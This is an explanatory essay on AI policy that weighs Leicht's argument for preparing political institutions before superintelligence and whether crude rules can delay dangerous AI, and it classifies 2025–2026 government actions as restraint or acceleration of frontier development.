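In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects the worst mistakes in the years between the widespread use of human-level AI and the arrival of superintelligence. States can shape what happens then, because large AI systems need computing power and electricity that are hard to hide. But he thinks proposals written now will mostly fail to address what matters, because nobody knows enough about superintelligence. In his view, only human-level AI will show what comes next and make politicians willing to take drastic steps.

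By then, governments may be poorly placed to make good decisions. Leicht expects human-level AI to put many office workers out of a job, which could lead to anything from a crackdown on AI to unaffordable welfare promises. Countries without access to the best systems might fall behind and consider striking before a rival became too strong. Officials who barely understood the technology would face so many emergencies at once that they would struggle to tell which mattered. Under this pressure, a government might hastily nationalise AI and leave power permanently concentrated, or write bad rules into the training of later systems.

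Leicht therefore advises people to prepare the political system instead of drafting rules for superintelligence. He suggests they work with unions and parties on job losses before positions harden, spread access to AI more evenly between countries, and bring people who understand the technology into government. In an earlier essay, he warned AI's supporters against tying themselves to one party, because the other might respond with "vengefully strict regulation" when it returned to power.

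Leicht says his argument does not apply if AI goes from human level to superintelligence very quickly. It also depends on the public seeing human-level AI at work before superintelligence is close, which may not happen if laboratories automate their own research first. He suggests competitive open-source models as one way to share access, but this could increase alignment risk because nobody can recall a dangerous model after its weights are public.

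Leicht's advice to wait before drafting rules is the least convincing part of his argument. As the *Exxon Valdez* case showed, governments in a crisis tend to use proposals that already exist. If nobody has prepared a good rule for frontier models, officials will turn to a bad one. Leicht accepts this reasoning for job losses, where he says it matters to be first with a sound proposal.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, share his fear of a backlash but prefer to prepare specific measures now. They would set thresholds in advance for when automated AI research becomes too risky. If AI crossed one, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are unsure whether this policy would do more good than harm. Their list includes better verification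 and diplomacy, but also a longer American lead over China to buy time, so it draws on both of Karnofsky's frames.

### When a crude rule buys time

People who expect alignment to be very hard have less reason to fear badly designed rules. If developers are about to build something they can't control, a year's delay is valuable even if legislators impose it for the wrong reason. Governments can also repeal a bad law later, whereas they may be unable to reverse a loss of control.

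Regulation also doesn't have to be well designed to delay a technology. In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace pointed out that the American drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A kills hundreds of thousands of people a year.

In the simple model of a race between response and danger, the response had a 57% chance of coming first when it took an average of three years and the danger took an average of four. If a crude rule slows AI enough to raise the four years to five, the chance rises to 63%. But if the rule also makes politicians complacent, so that the effective response takes four years, the chance falls to 56%, slightly lower than with no rule. A crude rule helps only if it delays the danger by a larger proportion than it delays the response.

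The merit of a crude rule also depends on whom it slows. Fist and colleagues cite broad bans on new data centres as an example of poor reasoning, and want interventions not to disadvantage the more cautious laboratories and countries. Critics of the Fable 5 suspension similarly complained that it gave Chinese developers time to catch up, NDTV Profit reports. The case for crude rules is therefore strongest when they slow every frontier developer at once, which few national or local measures can do.

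### Restraint, acceleration or neither

The table classifies the main government actions of 2025 and 2026 by their likely effect on frontier development. Actions classed as restraint limit developers or make them take precautions, while those classed as acceleration remove limits or help developers move faster.

| Action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models, from August 2025 | Restraint | Developers must assess and reduce the risk of losing control |
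| California and New York frontier laws, late 2025 | Mild restraint | Developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| Suspension of Fable 5, June 2026 | Brief restraint | It kept two frontier models off the market for almost three weeks |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Acceleration | It promised faster permits for data centres and fewer rules |
| China's "AI Plus" plan, August 2025 | Acceleration | It set targets for spreading AI through the economy |
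| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Minor acceleration | It put public money into AI for science |
| US order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Acceleration | It tried to remove limits before a federal law replaced them |
| US approval of H200 sales to China, December 2025 | Acceleration | It offered Chinese developers better chips |
| US plan for national champions, November 2026 | Acceleration | It would help AI companies sell more |
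| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Neither | Its review is voluntary and looks for hacking ability |
| Delay to EU high-risk rules, July 2026 | Neither | It concerns uses of AI such as hiring |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Neither so far | Nobody can enforce it |
| US order renaming AI, September 2026 | Neither | It changed only official vocabulary |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | Neither so far | Neither country has accepted a limit on development |
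| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Neither so far | It has yet to make recommendations |
| Justice Department AI task force, November 2026 | Neither | It pursues foreign agents, criminals and fraud |

Several of these measures are hard to judge. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the June order, although voluntary, builds a structure for reviewing models before release. A later government could make that review compulsory. The order described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" but put no new limits on developers. The Justice Department's task force might protect American AI from theft and fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), but it has no evident role in model safety.

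The cases differ most clearly in who acted. Lasting restraint came from the EU and two American states, which are not responsible for winning a military contest with China. Every case of acceleration in the table came from the US federal government or the Chinese government, which see themselves as rivals for leadership. California passed its law even though most of the leading American developers are based there, so having a lot of money at stake does not rule out restraint.

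Competition also weakened restraint in Washington. Trump was due to sign a broader version of the June order on 21 May but postponed it after reported calls from David Sacks and technology executives, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) says there were concerns that the earlier version could hurt American competitiveness.

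The suspension of Fable 5 is an exception, but it came from the same way of thinking. Officials wanted to keep foreigners away from a hacking tool, and Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone only because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality, according to Tech Policy Press. A government focused on competition will evidently restrain a model that an enemy could use. It has less reason to act on a model that might escape its developers, unless it sees the escape as a threat to national security.

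Most of the American measures to speed up AI came before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which counts against the simplest version of the fear that alarm leads to acceleration. Since the attack, Washington has mainly produced talks, task forces and promises. Fear of falling behind a rival seems to make governments accelerate, whereas fear of accidents has so far led to few binding federal measures. This evidence covers only a few months of one administration. On the day of its accord with industry, its vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

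The accord is the action most likely to change class soon. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to have the promised internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. If an auditor's objection delays a model, the accord will have restrained development without a law.
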